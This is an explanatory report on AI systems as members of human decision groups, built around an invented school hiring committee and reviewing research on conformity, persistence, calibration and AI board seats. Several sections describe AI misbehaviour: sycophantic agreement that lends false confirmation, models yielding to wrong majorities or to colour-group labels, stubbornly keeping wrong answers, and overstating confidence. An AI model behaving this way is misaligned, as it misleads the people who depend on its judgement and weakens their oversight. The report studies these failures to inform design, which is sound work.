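The researchers calculated the ratio in the last column from the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds. For each word, they counted how often agents and people had used it in the three rounds beginning with its first appearance, and adjusted for the number of agents and people. Suppose the agents as a group used "triangle" eight times, and so did the people. There were half as many agents as people, so each agent used it twice as often on average, and the word gets a score of two-thirds. A score of one-half means that the average agent and the average person used the word equally often. The ratio is the average score across all these words, with more common words counting for more, and it measures the agents'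 influence on wording.

Applying the same calculation to groups of sentences with similar meanings gives the agents' influence on ideas. If people introduce the idea that the figure is a sitting rabbit and agents supply many of the words used to describe it, the agents have more influence on wording than on ideas. To get the ratio, the researchers add 0.01 to both scores, which avoids dividing by zero, and then divide the score for ideas by the score for wording. A ratio below one means that the agents influenced wording more than ideas.

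Without added instructions, the agents scored 0.607 for wording. Their ideas-to-wording ratio of 0.599 implies a score of about 0.36 for ideas, which is less than an equal contribution for their numbers. With persistent agents the ratio more than doubled, but their influence on ideas may not have doubled, because the ratio also rises if influence on wording falls.

Judging by the number of participants, there was only one group of 24 for each set of instructions. The members of each group influenced one another, so their final sentences are not independent results. If somebody happened to introduce a memorable description early on, a group could reach a different consensus whatever the agents did. The researchers would need to repeat each version with many groups to show that the instructions made the difference.

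The task also has no right answer, and the agents' instructions said so. No partner could produce evidence that the figure was a rabbit rather than an arrangement of triangles, so an agent that kept to its own description was not ignoring evidence. The experiment shows that persistence can affect whose ideas a group adopts and how closely its members agree, but it can't show whether persistence leads to better or worse decisions. If the hiring AI is right about A, less agreement on B might be an improvement.

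The hiring AI also makes up a third of its group, but the experiment is only loosely comparable. Its eight agents started out alike, so people kept meeting similar descriptions from different partners. A single AI on a committee of three can repeat its view, but the other members won't also hear that view from copies of it.

When people looked back at some of their exchanges after the game, they were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. They were more willing if the description was close to what the rest of the group was saying. People may therefore resist an AI's wording at first but adopt it once the rest of the group has.

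People were usually reluctant to adopt an AI's descriptions, but in the group with 75% agents they were inclined to adopt them. However, they agreed less with the group's final description than people did in the group with only three agents. They may have yielded without being persuaded, but the evidence is weak because the group with 75% agents included only six people.

### When the AI agrees too easily

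The accommodating agents did no measurable harm to consensus, but there was no correct figure for the group to miss. When there is a right answer, an AI that agrees too easily can do harm, because people may take its agreement as confirmation.

On 30 November 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a model that identifies when an AI assistant is likely to make a person's decisions more accurate, when it will make them less accurate, and how to intervene (Zewe, 2026, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*). According to Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ*, the model covers two human errors. People may trust the AI more or less than its abilities deserve, or overlook how much of its information they already have.

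The second error leads them to count the same information twice, once as their own knowledge and again when the AI repeats it. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a radiologist reaches a wrong diagnosis and the AI agrees. She takes this as an independent check and doesn't look for more information. If the person and the AI share much of the same information and the person ignores this, the two together can do worse than either alone.

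The AI in this example may have read the same scan and reached the same wrong conclusion without being compliant. Compliance adds to the problem because a compliant AI agrees even when it reads the evidence differently.

Suppose Ruth is right 70% of the time and the AI, judging independently, is right 80% of the time. She tells the AI her choice, and the AI may defer to her if it disagrees. The table shows how strongly the AI's agreement then supports her choice.

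| When the AI disagrees with Ruth | How often it ends up agreeing with her | How often she is right when it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| It never gives way | 62% | 90% |
| It gives way half the time | 81% | 78% |
| It always gives way | 100% | 70% |

If Ruth believes that the AI never gives way, she will be 90% sure whenever it agrees with her. If it in fact always gives way, it will agree every time, so she will be 90% sure in every case but right in only 70%. She may then see no need to telephone B's previous school. Had the AI kept to its own judgement, it would often have warned her by disagreeing when she was wrong.

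Omar can be misled in the same way if the AI switches to B only because Ruth prefers it. He would be facing only Ruth's judgement, whereas the teacher in the essay committees who doubted herself when the AI's ranking matched her colleague's was at least facing two separate judgements.

Consulting an AI can still be worthwhile. Sky News Arabia reports that when the MIT researchers applied their model to people's answers on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas, AI help improved accuracy overall. Matching people's trust in the AI to its abilities was associated with a further gain of 2.6 percentage points. The work concerns one person and one assistant, so neither result shows how a committee would do.

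Sky News Arabia advises people to separate what they told the AI from what it added. An AI member can make this easier by saying what its agreement is based on. It might tell the committee, "I also rank B first, but only because of the trial lesson that Omar described. I have no other evidence about B's teaching." Ruth would then know that the AI had not confirmed Omar's account, and that the committee could still learn something new by calling B's previous school.

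## Whether language models hold or abandon a position under pressure

How much Ruth can learn from the AI's agreement depends on how often it gives in when it disagrees, and she can't find that out in one meeting. Researchers can measure this before a model joins a committee by asking it questions with known answers and controlling what the other members tell it.

### Two error rates

When someone disagrees with a language model, it can abandon a right answer or keep a wrong one. Its drop rate is the share of right first answers that it abandons under mistaken pressure. Its missed-correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that it fails to fix after a sound correction.

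Compliance raises the drop rate and stubbornness raises the missed-correction rate. Both rates depend on whether the answer was right, so they don't measure whether the model had good reason to change it. If Omar reads out a forged letter that nobody could have recognised as a forgery, and an AI drops a right answer because of it, the drop rate rises even though the AI has not been compliant.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) tested models in conversations that already contained their answer to a trivia question. Another speaker then argued for a different answer. The model's first answer was right in half the conversations and wrong in the other half. The table applies the results for Mistral-7B, a small language model, to 100 right and 100 wrong first answers.

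| Mistral-7B | Right answers kept | Drop rate | Wrong answers corrected | Missed-correction rate | Right at the end, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 25 | 75% | 66 | 34% | 91 |
| After training only to resist | 65 | 35% | 22 | 78% | 87 |
| After training to resist and to accept | 53 | 47% | 59 | 41% | 112 |

Training only for firmness more than halved the drop rate but more than doubled the missed-correction rate, and the model finished with fewer right answers than before. A developer who tested only questions the model first answered correctly would have judged the training a success, because the model kept 65 of those answers instead of 25.

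The best training also depends on how often the AI is right when people object. On these figures, the model with firmness training alone would end up right more often than the one with balanced training if the AI's first answer were right in more than about 76% of disputes. That rate is hard to reach, because people object more often when the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, the AI was right in only 63% of its disagreements with Ruth. In 100 such disputes, the balanced model would end up right in 55 and the firm one in 49. These figures come from a small model answering trivia, so a school shouldn't use them, but the same calculation works with any model's two rates.

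### Seven wrong colleagues

Asch's participants went along with a unanimous wrong majority about 32% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a text version of his experiment on 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. None of the 12 is among the leading models of 2026.

Each model first answered a question alone. If the model was right, the researchers asked the same question in a new conversation, in which seven participants had all chosen the same wrong option without giving reasons. They counted how often the model chose that option too. The nine tasks included science questions, logic problems and comparing lines drawn in text characters.

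On average, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. The six that answered at least 70% of the questions correctly on their own conformed 10.4% of the time, about a third of the rate for Asch's human participants. The comparison is loose because Asch's participants sat in a room with the majority and judged lines they could plainly see, while the models mostly answered science and logic questions.

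Each model tended to conform most on the tasks it found hardest. Some of this may be reasonable, because a model has more reason to learn from seven others when it is unsure of the answer. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will still be right a quarter of the time, and the experiment counts those lucky guesses as right answers the model ought to defend.

The effect of what the researchers told the model about the other participants is harder to defend. The researchers labelled them as AI assistants or people, or assigned everyone to a meaningless blue or green group.

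| Who had answered | Conformity when answering directly | Conformity when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven participants without labels, all wrong | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Seven AI assistants, all wrong | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Seven people, all wrong | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Seven members of the model's own colour group, all wrong | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Seven members of the other colour group, all wrong | 4.2% | 4.8% |
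| Six AI assistants, wrong, and one person, right | 20.0% | 6.9% |

Models that answered directly followed their own colour group about four times as often as the other group, even though a colour label doesn't indicate who is likely to be right. They also conformed more to participants labelled as AI assistants than to unlabelled participants. Conformity to those labelled as people was slightly lower, and did not differ significantly from conformity to unlabelled participants.

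In Asch's experiment, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to about 5.5%. For the models, one unlabelled ally made no significant difference on average, though the four largest conformed slightly less. When the ally was a person and the majority was six AI assistants, the models conformed more than they did to an unlabelled majority with no ally. If a school put several AIs on its committee and they all made the same mistake, Omar's correct objection might therefore have little effect on any of them. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of these effects.

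This experiment measured only the drop rate. A model that ignored everybody would have had a perfect score.

### Following right and wrong answers alike

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested in one experiment whether colleagues' answers could correct a model and whether they could mislead it. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 questions and then saw the answers of six simulated colleagues, written as one-line messages such as "I go with (B)". In one version all six were right, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. The missed-correction rates in the table are calculated from the reported share of wrong answers that became right.

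| | Drop rate with six wrong colleagues | Missed-correction rate with six right colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 41.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 95.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 48.5% |

Qwen followed the others almost every time and Gemma hardly ever did, but neither model was good at telling right colleagues from wrong ones. A school would miss this if it tested only for firmness, which would lead it to choose Gemma, or only for openness, which would lead it to choose Qwen. Mistral followed colleagues who were wrong about 60% of the time and rejected those who were right about as often.

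The title's claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct is less secure. Qu and colleagues compared groups of six wrong or six right colleagues with a split group, in which three gave the right answer and three each gave a different wrong one. Six wrong colleagues raised the drop rate by 47 percentage points, while six right ones raised the share of corrected answers by only 19 points. But the right answer already led the split group by three votes to one. Six right votes only widened that lead, whereas six wrong votes reversed it, so the wrong votes should have the larger effect. The researchers also point out that questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder.

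Job titles also influenced the models. When one member of the split group had a title such as "team leader" or "research director", the drop rate rose from 15.6% to 20.6% and the share of corrected answers fell slightly. An AI that knows Ruth is the senior teacher may therefore give her opinion extra weight even on questions where seniority doesn't make her more likely to be right.

None of these colleagues gave a reason, so the experiment can't show how models respond to a good argument. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested rebuttals that included reasoning, and reports that models were more likely to accept better-reasoned ones and less likely to switch if their first answer was right. However, casual assertiveness was the most persuasive approach, succeeding 84.5% of the time and producing both right and wrong changes.

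The paper measures useful revision as the share of wrong answers that a model replaces with the rebuttal's answer, minus the share of right answers that it gives up. A model scores zero if it always yields or never yields.

### Assertive and accommodating models

Some models push their views harder than others. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, gave 12 models a 70-item questionnaire about situations such as negotiating and speaking in public. Scores ranged from 0, for always choosing the more compliant response, to 100, for always choosing the more persuasive one. "Compliant" here means accommodating in manner, not giving up a judgement without evidence.

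Scores ranged only from 86.0 to 94.6, so even the most accommodating models usually chose the assertive response. Models then played Werewolf, a game in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate the other six players. The others discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to remove suspects. With roles assigned at random, the more accommodating models won 54% to 57% of their games and the more assertive ones won 40% to 51%.

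He and colleagues also argue that an accommodating manner helps werewolves hide. Accommodating werewolves won 45% of 20 games across two arrangements, compared with 10% for assertive ones in two other arrangements. But the role-guessing scores published for each model imply that the same two accommodating werewolves, GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, won 45% of games in one arrangement and 20% in another. Chance and the choice of models for the other roles may matter as much as manner. The models also differ in ability, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

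Twelve people then played 20 games, each with one person and seven models. The person's side won seven of the ten games in which the person was on the villagers' side and eight of the ten in which the person was a werewolf. The researchers see the same pattern as in the games between models, but ten games of each kind are too few to confirm it, and the person's own skill could have decided several of them. A hiring committee also has no secret enemies, so the games are weak evidence that it should prefer an accommodating AI.

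### How one model can be both stubborn and compliant

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found two separate biases that could produce a mixture like Mistral's two high error rates, which may look contradictory.

The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, by asking it which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then told it that another language model had also answered, and gave that model's accuracy as a figure from 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictional, and its answer either agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it or was hidden. The researchers also either left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". They couldn't have done this with people, who would remember their first answer.

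When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer 85% of the time if it could not see its first answer, but only 39% of the time if it could. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even when it had received no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model the visible answer came from a different one. The model therefore favoured an answer because it was its own.

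The model also overreacted to disagreement. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each option, and compared the changes with what Bayes' rule requires. When the model's first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it about 1.1 times as far. Even when the adviser who disagreed was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance on a two-option question, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

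The two biases can partly cancel out. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule puts the probability that the model is right at

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The table applies the average biases to this invented case. When the answer was visible, the overreaction was about 2.0 times the correct change, after adjusting for the boost from seeing it.

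| | Confidence in the first answer after the disagreement | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 63% | Keep it |
| Model, first answer hidden | 37% | Switch |
| Model, first answer visible | 67% | Keep it |

The last result is close to the right one only because the model's unearned confidence in its own answer roughly offsets its overreaction to the adviser. With a different question or adviser, one bias could easily outweigh the other. The larger Gemma 3 and GPT-4o also showed both biases.

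The hiring AI's written ranking from the silent step stays visible in the conversation, so the AI may stick to it too firmly. Hiding the ranking from the AI might reduce this, but Gemma's results suggest that the AI could then give in too readily. The committee should keep its own copy of the ranking either way.

The near-correct weight on agreement may also be too high. The researchers told the model that its adviser had learned from exactly the same data. Two such models would probably share some mistakes, so their agreement should count for less than the calculation assumes.

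### Training on both kinds of case

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it both for keeping right answers and for accepting corrections that were right.

1. Two models answer a trivia question separately and then discuss it, for up to four turns in all.
2. At each turn, a model writes several alternative replies, for example one that accepts the other's answer and one that resists it. The conversation branches with each alternative.
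3. A reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it. A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to a right answer later.
4. The researchers pair alternative replies to the same message and train a model to prefer the one with the higher score, using a balanced mix of accepting and resisting.

Balanced training also helped Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model. Before the training, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 40% when somebody replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Afterwards, it stayed at 73%. The training also helped it work with a weaker model. Before, the pair did noticeably worse if the stronger model answered first, because it was then also the first to be influenced by the other. After the training, the order mattered much less.

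Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what made a smaller Llama model switch answers after this training. Switching depended on how probable the model rated the two answers, and the other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This works for trivia, because a model may recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It is less useful for Omar's news that A took over the exam classes only a few weeks before the exams. The AI has never come across that fact, so it has to judge whether Omar and the previous school are reliable.

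*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) extended the idea to conversations with three rounds of persuasion. It used one set of examples that rewarded only resistance to misinformation and a "Holistic" set that also rewarded accepting correct appeals. Both sets covered what the model said to the other speaker and which answer it then chose. An AI member's reply and its choice of answer both matter, because it could reply graciously to Omar and still leave its ranking unchanged.

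*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that rewarding these two behaviours is not enough. A model should resist pressure that contains no evidence, update on evidence from a reliable source, and reject evidence from an unreliable one. Earlier training of this kind taught models to resist bare assertions and accept statements that came with reasons, whether or not the source was reliable, so a model could learn to accept anything that looked like an argument. The paper reports that this training destroyed the original model's partial ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

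Its remedy is to train on examples that label the source's reliability and cover all of these cases. The model then learned to respond differently to good and bad sources, but training it only to imitate the same target answers did not have this effect. The paper describes the trained model as approximately Bayesian on the paper's own benchmark, though it tends to update slightly too little. Claims made in a hiring committee rarely come with reliability labels. Omar's account of a phone call may sound as detailed as his account of a rumour he heard at a conference, so the AI may need to ask how he knows.

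### Prompts

A school that buys a finished model can't retrain it, but it can change the instructions. In Soffer's experiment, asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. The experiment left out cases where a model's first answer was wrong, so it couldn't show whether the models also became worse at accepting corrections.

Qu and colleagues tested two instructions, both when the model's colleagues were right and when they were wrong. Step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to drop their answer when all six colleagues were wrong, but also less willing to accept a right consensus. Asking a model to reflect on the conversation and revise its answer if necessary made it less willing to change its answer in either case. Like firmness training, these instructions mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. The models were small, and a stronger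 one might make better use of time to reason, but a school would have to check both error rates to find out.

### Scoring how far a model moves

A count of changed answers misses a justified fall in confidence from 80% to 63%, because the model keeps its answer.

Kumaran's experiment suggests a better test:

1. Record the AI's probability that A is better.
2. Give it one new piece of information whose reliability the tester has fixed in advance.
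3. Calculate the new probability with Bayes' rule.
4. Compare that with the AI's new probability, noting whether it moved too far or not far enough.

Kumaran and colleagues could calculate the correct change because they had invented the adviser and its accuracy, but nobody knows how accurate Ruth is at choosing teachers. A developer could still test an AI on invented hiring files where it is clear which way the AI's probability for A should move. If Ruth only repeats that she prefers B, the probability should stay the same. If Omar reports that A barely taught the exam classes, it should fall. If both teachers cite the same trial lesson, the second mention should not change the probability unless it adds a new detail.

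The tester should also run each case with the ranking reversed. Otherwise an AI that prefers exam results to everything else could look firm in one case and stubborn in the next.

### Users, colleagues and authority

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published rules for how each company's models should behave. Soffer and colleagues observe that developers document at length how models should treat users but write much less about how they should treat other AI agents. Both documents' rules about other agents cover whose instructions a model should follow, and direct it to treat the output of tools and subordinate agents as information. They don't specify how much weight a model should give another agent's answer that contradicts its own.

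Rules about authority can settle who decides. If the school has given Ruth and Omar that authority, the AI can accept B while still ranking A first. But Ruth's right to appoint B is not evidence that B teaches better, so an instruction to respect her decision shouldn't change the AI's ranking.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to a widely used product because it had made the model sycophantic. Soffer and colleagues argue that conformity among AI agents is a different problem, because training on people's preferences can reward a model for pleasing its user but not for pleasing a third party in the conversation. Sycophancy also would not easily explain why the models in their experiment followed AI assistants more than people.

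On a hiring committee, the two problems overlap because Ruth and Omar give the AI instructions, as users do, and also state their own judgements, as colleagues do. A developer who has made a model less flattering to users should therefore still test it with two colleagues who agree with each other.

### When models play the committee

Most of these experiments used scripted colleagues, which lets researchers give every model exactly the same objection. Shao's simulation of a logic-puzzle discussion gives several reasons not to trust a committee decision reached with models playing Ruth and Omar as well, though that setup would be convenient. In the simulation, model groups agreed far more often than the human groups they copied.

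About 20% of the people in the original discussions never posted a message, but only 0.2% of the simulated participants stayed silent. A simulated committee would therefore be a poor test of whether an AI can draw out a quiet member like Omar.

Models can also agree without discussion. When Shao prevented the simulated participants from seeing one another's messages, 31% of groups in the model's chat mode still ended with identical answers, as did 91% in its reasoning mode. With messages visible, the figures rose to 87% and 100%, and the share of chat-mode groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from about 5% to 32%. A researcher who saw only the final agreement in reasoning mode might attribute it to persuasion, when it came mostly from one model solving the same puzzle several times.

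Researchers also can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement. In a small second study, Shao simulated 20 students in five groups who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The simulated students held on to their opinions more than the real ones did. The study was too small to show that opinion questions always have this effect, but it makes the puzzle results a poor guide to a committee that has to weigh exam results against care for struggling pupils.

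Reminding the simulated participants of their starting beliefs at every turn did not make their groups more like the human ones. Scripted objections can still show how an AI's ranking changes when Ruth repeats herself or Omar brings news, but not whether the real Omar would mention the news in front of Ruth, or whether Ruth would read the file after the AI had objected twice.

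## When the AI speaks, how sure it sounds and whether it votes

A developer who has tested how a model responds to objections still has to decide when it will speak on a committee, how it will express doubt and whether it gets a vote. These choices can change what Ruth and Omar decide even if the model's ranking stays the same.

### Speaking after the people have committed

On the hiring committee, Ruth and Omar write down their rankings before they see the AI's. Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment gives this practice some support. Students who first wrote down their own answer went along with the wrong majority far less often than those who didn't. It made little difference whether they signed the sheet and handed it in or expected to throw it away.

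In that experiment the majority was wrong whenever it mattered, so anything that made students resist it also made them more accurate. Writing down a ranking could equally make Ruth slower to accept a good point from the AI, and the experiment could not measure that drawback.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's recommendation to people working alone. Some participants had to decide before they saw the recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three delays made participants less likely to follow wrong advice than showing the recommendation and its explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

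Once everyone has committed to an answer, it may matter less whether the AI speaks before or after the discussion. In Natali's small set of groups solving puzzles, all members first answered alone, and the groups did about equally well in either order.

Groups need some protection from an AI that speaks early. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Foster and Coovert in which a simulated agent's recommendations significantly influenced groups of students, whether or not the recommendations were true. In the procedure the hiring committee borrows, members present their rankings in random order, so the AI goes first one time in three. Ruth and Omar can't change what they have written, but Omar might leave out a reason when he presents if the AI has just contradicted it. The AI should therefore present last.

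The AI shouldn't wait much longer than that. If it first mentions a doubt about B in the fourteenth minute of a 15-minute discussion, nobody has time to call B's previous school. Some designers avoid the problem by never having the AI interrupt. Yang and colleagues put a model's predictions in the corner of the slides doctors already used in their meetings, and Zheng and colleagues report that the doctors accepted this well. But doctors can then read the prediction before forming their own view.

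### How sure the AI sounds

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Miscalibration can change a committee's choice. Suppose Ruth and Omar judge independently, are each right 70% of the time and both prefer B, while the AI chooses A with 90% confidence. If the others accept the AI's stated confidence, they will calculate a 62% chance that A is right. If the AI is right in only 70% of the cases where it claims 90%, the actual chance is 30%.

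Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that language models tended to overstate their confidence when asked how sure they were. The models they tested are now several generations old, so a school would need newer results for the model it plans to use. It makes too few appointments to get those results from its own decisions.

People also infer confidence from things that have little to do with accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations. Readers overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers judged better after the researchers reworded the explanations to express confidence that matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. An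 AI that fills its three minutes with fluent reasons for A may therefore sound surer than one that makes the same case in two sentences.

An AI can help people by admitting doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with an AI's help. When the AI began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

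A hedge is useful only if the AI doesn't use it for everything. If it says "I'm not sure" about every candidate, Ruth can't tell a near tie from a strong preference. Hedging words are also vague, since Ruth may hear "probably" as 60% and Omar as 85%. A percentage avoids this but can look more precise than the evidence behind it. The AI can reduce both problems by giving a number and the evidence for it, for example: "I put A slightly ahead, at 54%. I based that on the exam results, and I did not see the trial lesson."

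The human members' own confidence matters too. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. But everyone forecast the same share, and if its price had risen sharply, the optimists might have been more accurate. The experiment also compared AI with colleagues, so it doesn't show how a group containing both would do.

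### What boards announced and what the AI did

Deep Knowledge's AI "board member" of 2014 was an observer. In 2016 Tieto, a Finnish IT company, said an AI would join its leadership team's meetings and vote on the direction of the business. Zheng and colleagues warn that such announcements may be mainly marketing, and they cite no decision that either AI changed.

International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a non-voting board seat for an AI observer called Aiden Insight. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, explains that Aiden Insight follows discussions live, picks out themes and makes recommendations. An observer that does this can influence a board a good deal without a vote.

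SKAI, the neural network on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has the best-documented seat. It was elected on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven board meetings that followed that year, according to the fund's annual report (Samruk-Kazyna, *Board of Directors and its Committees*). At a government briefing reported in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that the board considers three to seven items at each meeting, and that SKAI gives an opinion on each and votes on that basis. The managing director added that SKAI had voted for practically all of them, as had the other directors.

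When all the other directors vote for a proposal, SKAI's vote can't change the result. Its opinions may have influenced them before they voted, but neither the briefing nor the annual report gives an example. SKAI votes yes almost every time, which could mean that it is compliant or that only sound proposals reach the board.

SKAI also has a more limited role than its title suggests. According to the annual report, the board decides by simple majority after its committees have studied each issue in depth, and SKAI is not listed as a member of the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee. The fund notified the stock exchange that it had elected SKAI as an independent director, but *Board of Directors*, in Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, lists four independent directors, all of them people, and lists SKAI simply as a member.

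Ospanov, a lawyer writing for the firm Unicase, notes that SKAI depends on human operators to upload its papers, configure its part in meetings and perhaps sign its ballots. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their duties, and these arrangements might count as delegation. Signing ballots is a practical problem because directors often vote without meeting. Only five of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were in person, so at least two of the seven since SKAI's election were votes in absentia. SKAI took part in at least one of those votes. An operator who chooses what SKAI reads could also affect how it votes.

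SKAI's right to sit on the board is in dispute. The fund argues that the law governing it lets the state, as sole shareholder, elect the board's members. Ospanov replies that this rule settles only who elects directors, and that the general rule requiring a director to be a natural person still applies. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (TASS, 2026) reports that the financial regulator takes the same view, citing a letter that an association of minority shareholders published. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal and fiduciary responsibility, meaning a duty to act in the company's interest. The fund's online list of directors still includes SKAI, alongside a member who joined in April 2026, three months after the letter.

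In November 2026, after the authorities detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of corruption, the board's chairman promised stronger boards and more personal responsibility for managers (Interfax, 2026, *В Казахстане скоро назначат нового главу госфонда "Самрук-Казына"*). Two weeks later the country's president criticised the fund's "ineffective boards of directors" (The Astana Times, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). It would be unfair to count this against SKAI, because the president was describing long-standing problems across a large holding company, and nobody knows what its boards would have done without an AI.

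### ChatGPT in the executive meetings

In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) describe taking ChatGPT into a series of executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian company that sells wool sneakers and has revenue of $85 million. Business Report's summary credits the trial to a team from Cambridge University. This seems to be mistaken, since the version published by the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, mentions a Cambridge experiment only as an earlier laboratory study.

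According to the summary, ChatGPT was useful largely because its long lists interrupted the managers, slowing them down and making them consider options they might otherwise have missed. This worked only when the managers were actively engaged. The finding is hard to reconcile with other groups' complaints about AIs that post too much, though executives planning a business may have more use for a list of options than three people choosing between two candidates. The trial covered one company, Giesswein, and had no comparable meetings without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT improved the company's decisions.

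None of these cases supplies that evidence. A board could try to collect some by consulting its AI on a random half of its agenda items. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 issues in 2025, which would give about 40 decisions a year with the AI and 40 without. If the AI raised the share of good decisions from 70% to 80%, a study with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 290 decisions in each group, or more than seven years of meetings. Somebody would also have to judge which decisions had been good. A board could at least find out sooner how often the AI changes anyone's mind, by having directors record a provisional vote before they read its opinion.

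### Whether the AI should vote

Zheng and colleagues describe three roles that the legal scholar Martin Petrin proposed for AI on boards. Assisted AI offers suggestions, advisory AI shares the right to decide, and autonomous AI decides alone. The term "advisory" can mislead, because an adviser ordinarily has no vote. Petrin expects AI's rights to grow and thinks this would make decisions more objective and closer to a company's mission. Zheng and colleagues add that an AI in a subordinate position may contribute less than it could.

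An AI's vote matters more in a smaller group. On a board of seven people and one AI, the AI's vote can change the outcome only when the people are almost evenly divided. On the hiring committee, the AI's vote settles every disagreement between Ruth and Omar. If they are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, they agree on the right candidate in 49% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 9% and disagree in 42%. The table compares ways of settling those disagreements.

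| Who settles a split between Ruth and Omar | How often the school chooses correctly |
|---|---|
| The AI, right 80% of the time, by voting | 82.6% |
| The headteacher, right 70% of the time, without consulting the AI | 78.4% |
| The headteacher, who always follows the AI | 82.6% |
| A coin | 70% |

If the AI loses its vote, the school does about four percentage points worse when the headteacher ignores the AI, and no worse when the headteacher follows it. The gain comes from using the AI's judgement, which doesn't require giving it a vote. But if the headteacher follows it every time without looking at the files, the AI is in effect making the decision.

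The main objection to giving the AI a vote is accountability. Hilb, whom Zheng and colleagues cite, worries that sharing decision rights with an AI challenges existing rules on who is liable. A rejected candidate can ask Omar to justify his vote, and an employment tribunal can question him, but questioning the AI would have no consequences for it.

Supporters of a vote can reply that when two people and one AI decide by majority, every winning candidate has at least one person's vote, so somebody can always answer for the choice. But with two AIs and one person, as in Hu's bridge experiment, the AIs could impose a choice that no human had supported. Even with one AI, Omar might defend a narrow decision by saying that the AI's vote decided it. The school could prevent this by requiring whoever votes with the AI to explain the choice without citing the AI's vote.

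A different objection applies when the choice depends on what people want. Jannach and colleagues favour systems that help a group exchange preferences over systems that judge which options deserve the group's attention. That makes sense for friends picking a film. A school's hiring committee also has facts to get right, so its AI needs to be able to state a view. But people who can answer to the school's parents and pupils should still decide what the school values.

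Letting the AI speak but not vote therefore looks like the better default for the hiring committee. Split votes would go to the headteacher, who would read the AI's reasons before deciding. This is a judgement about responsibility, and no experiment has shown that committees choose worse when an AI votes.

### One procedure for the hiring committee

The procedure below works with or without a vote. It uses the invented figures from earlier, in which the AI is right 80% of the time on the files and Ruth and Omar are each right 65% of the time. Each step is marked as tested, inferred from related evidence, or untested.

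1. Record an independent ranking. During the silent step, the AI writes that it ranks A first at 80%, because the exam results of A's classes rose two years running. It notes that it did not see the trial lessons, and that it would change its ranking if the results turned out not to be A's work. Tested, though on individuals: writing an answer first made people yield less. Nobody knows whether it makes committees with an AI more accurate.

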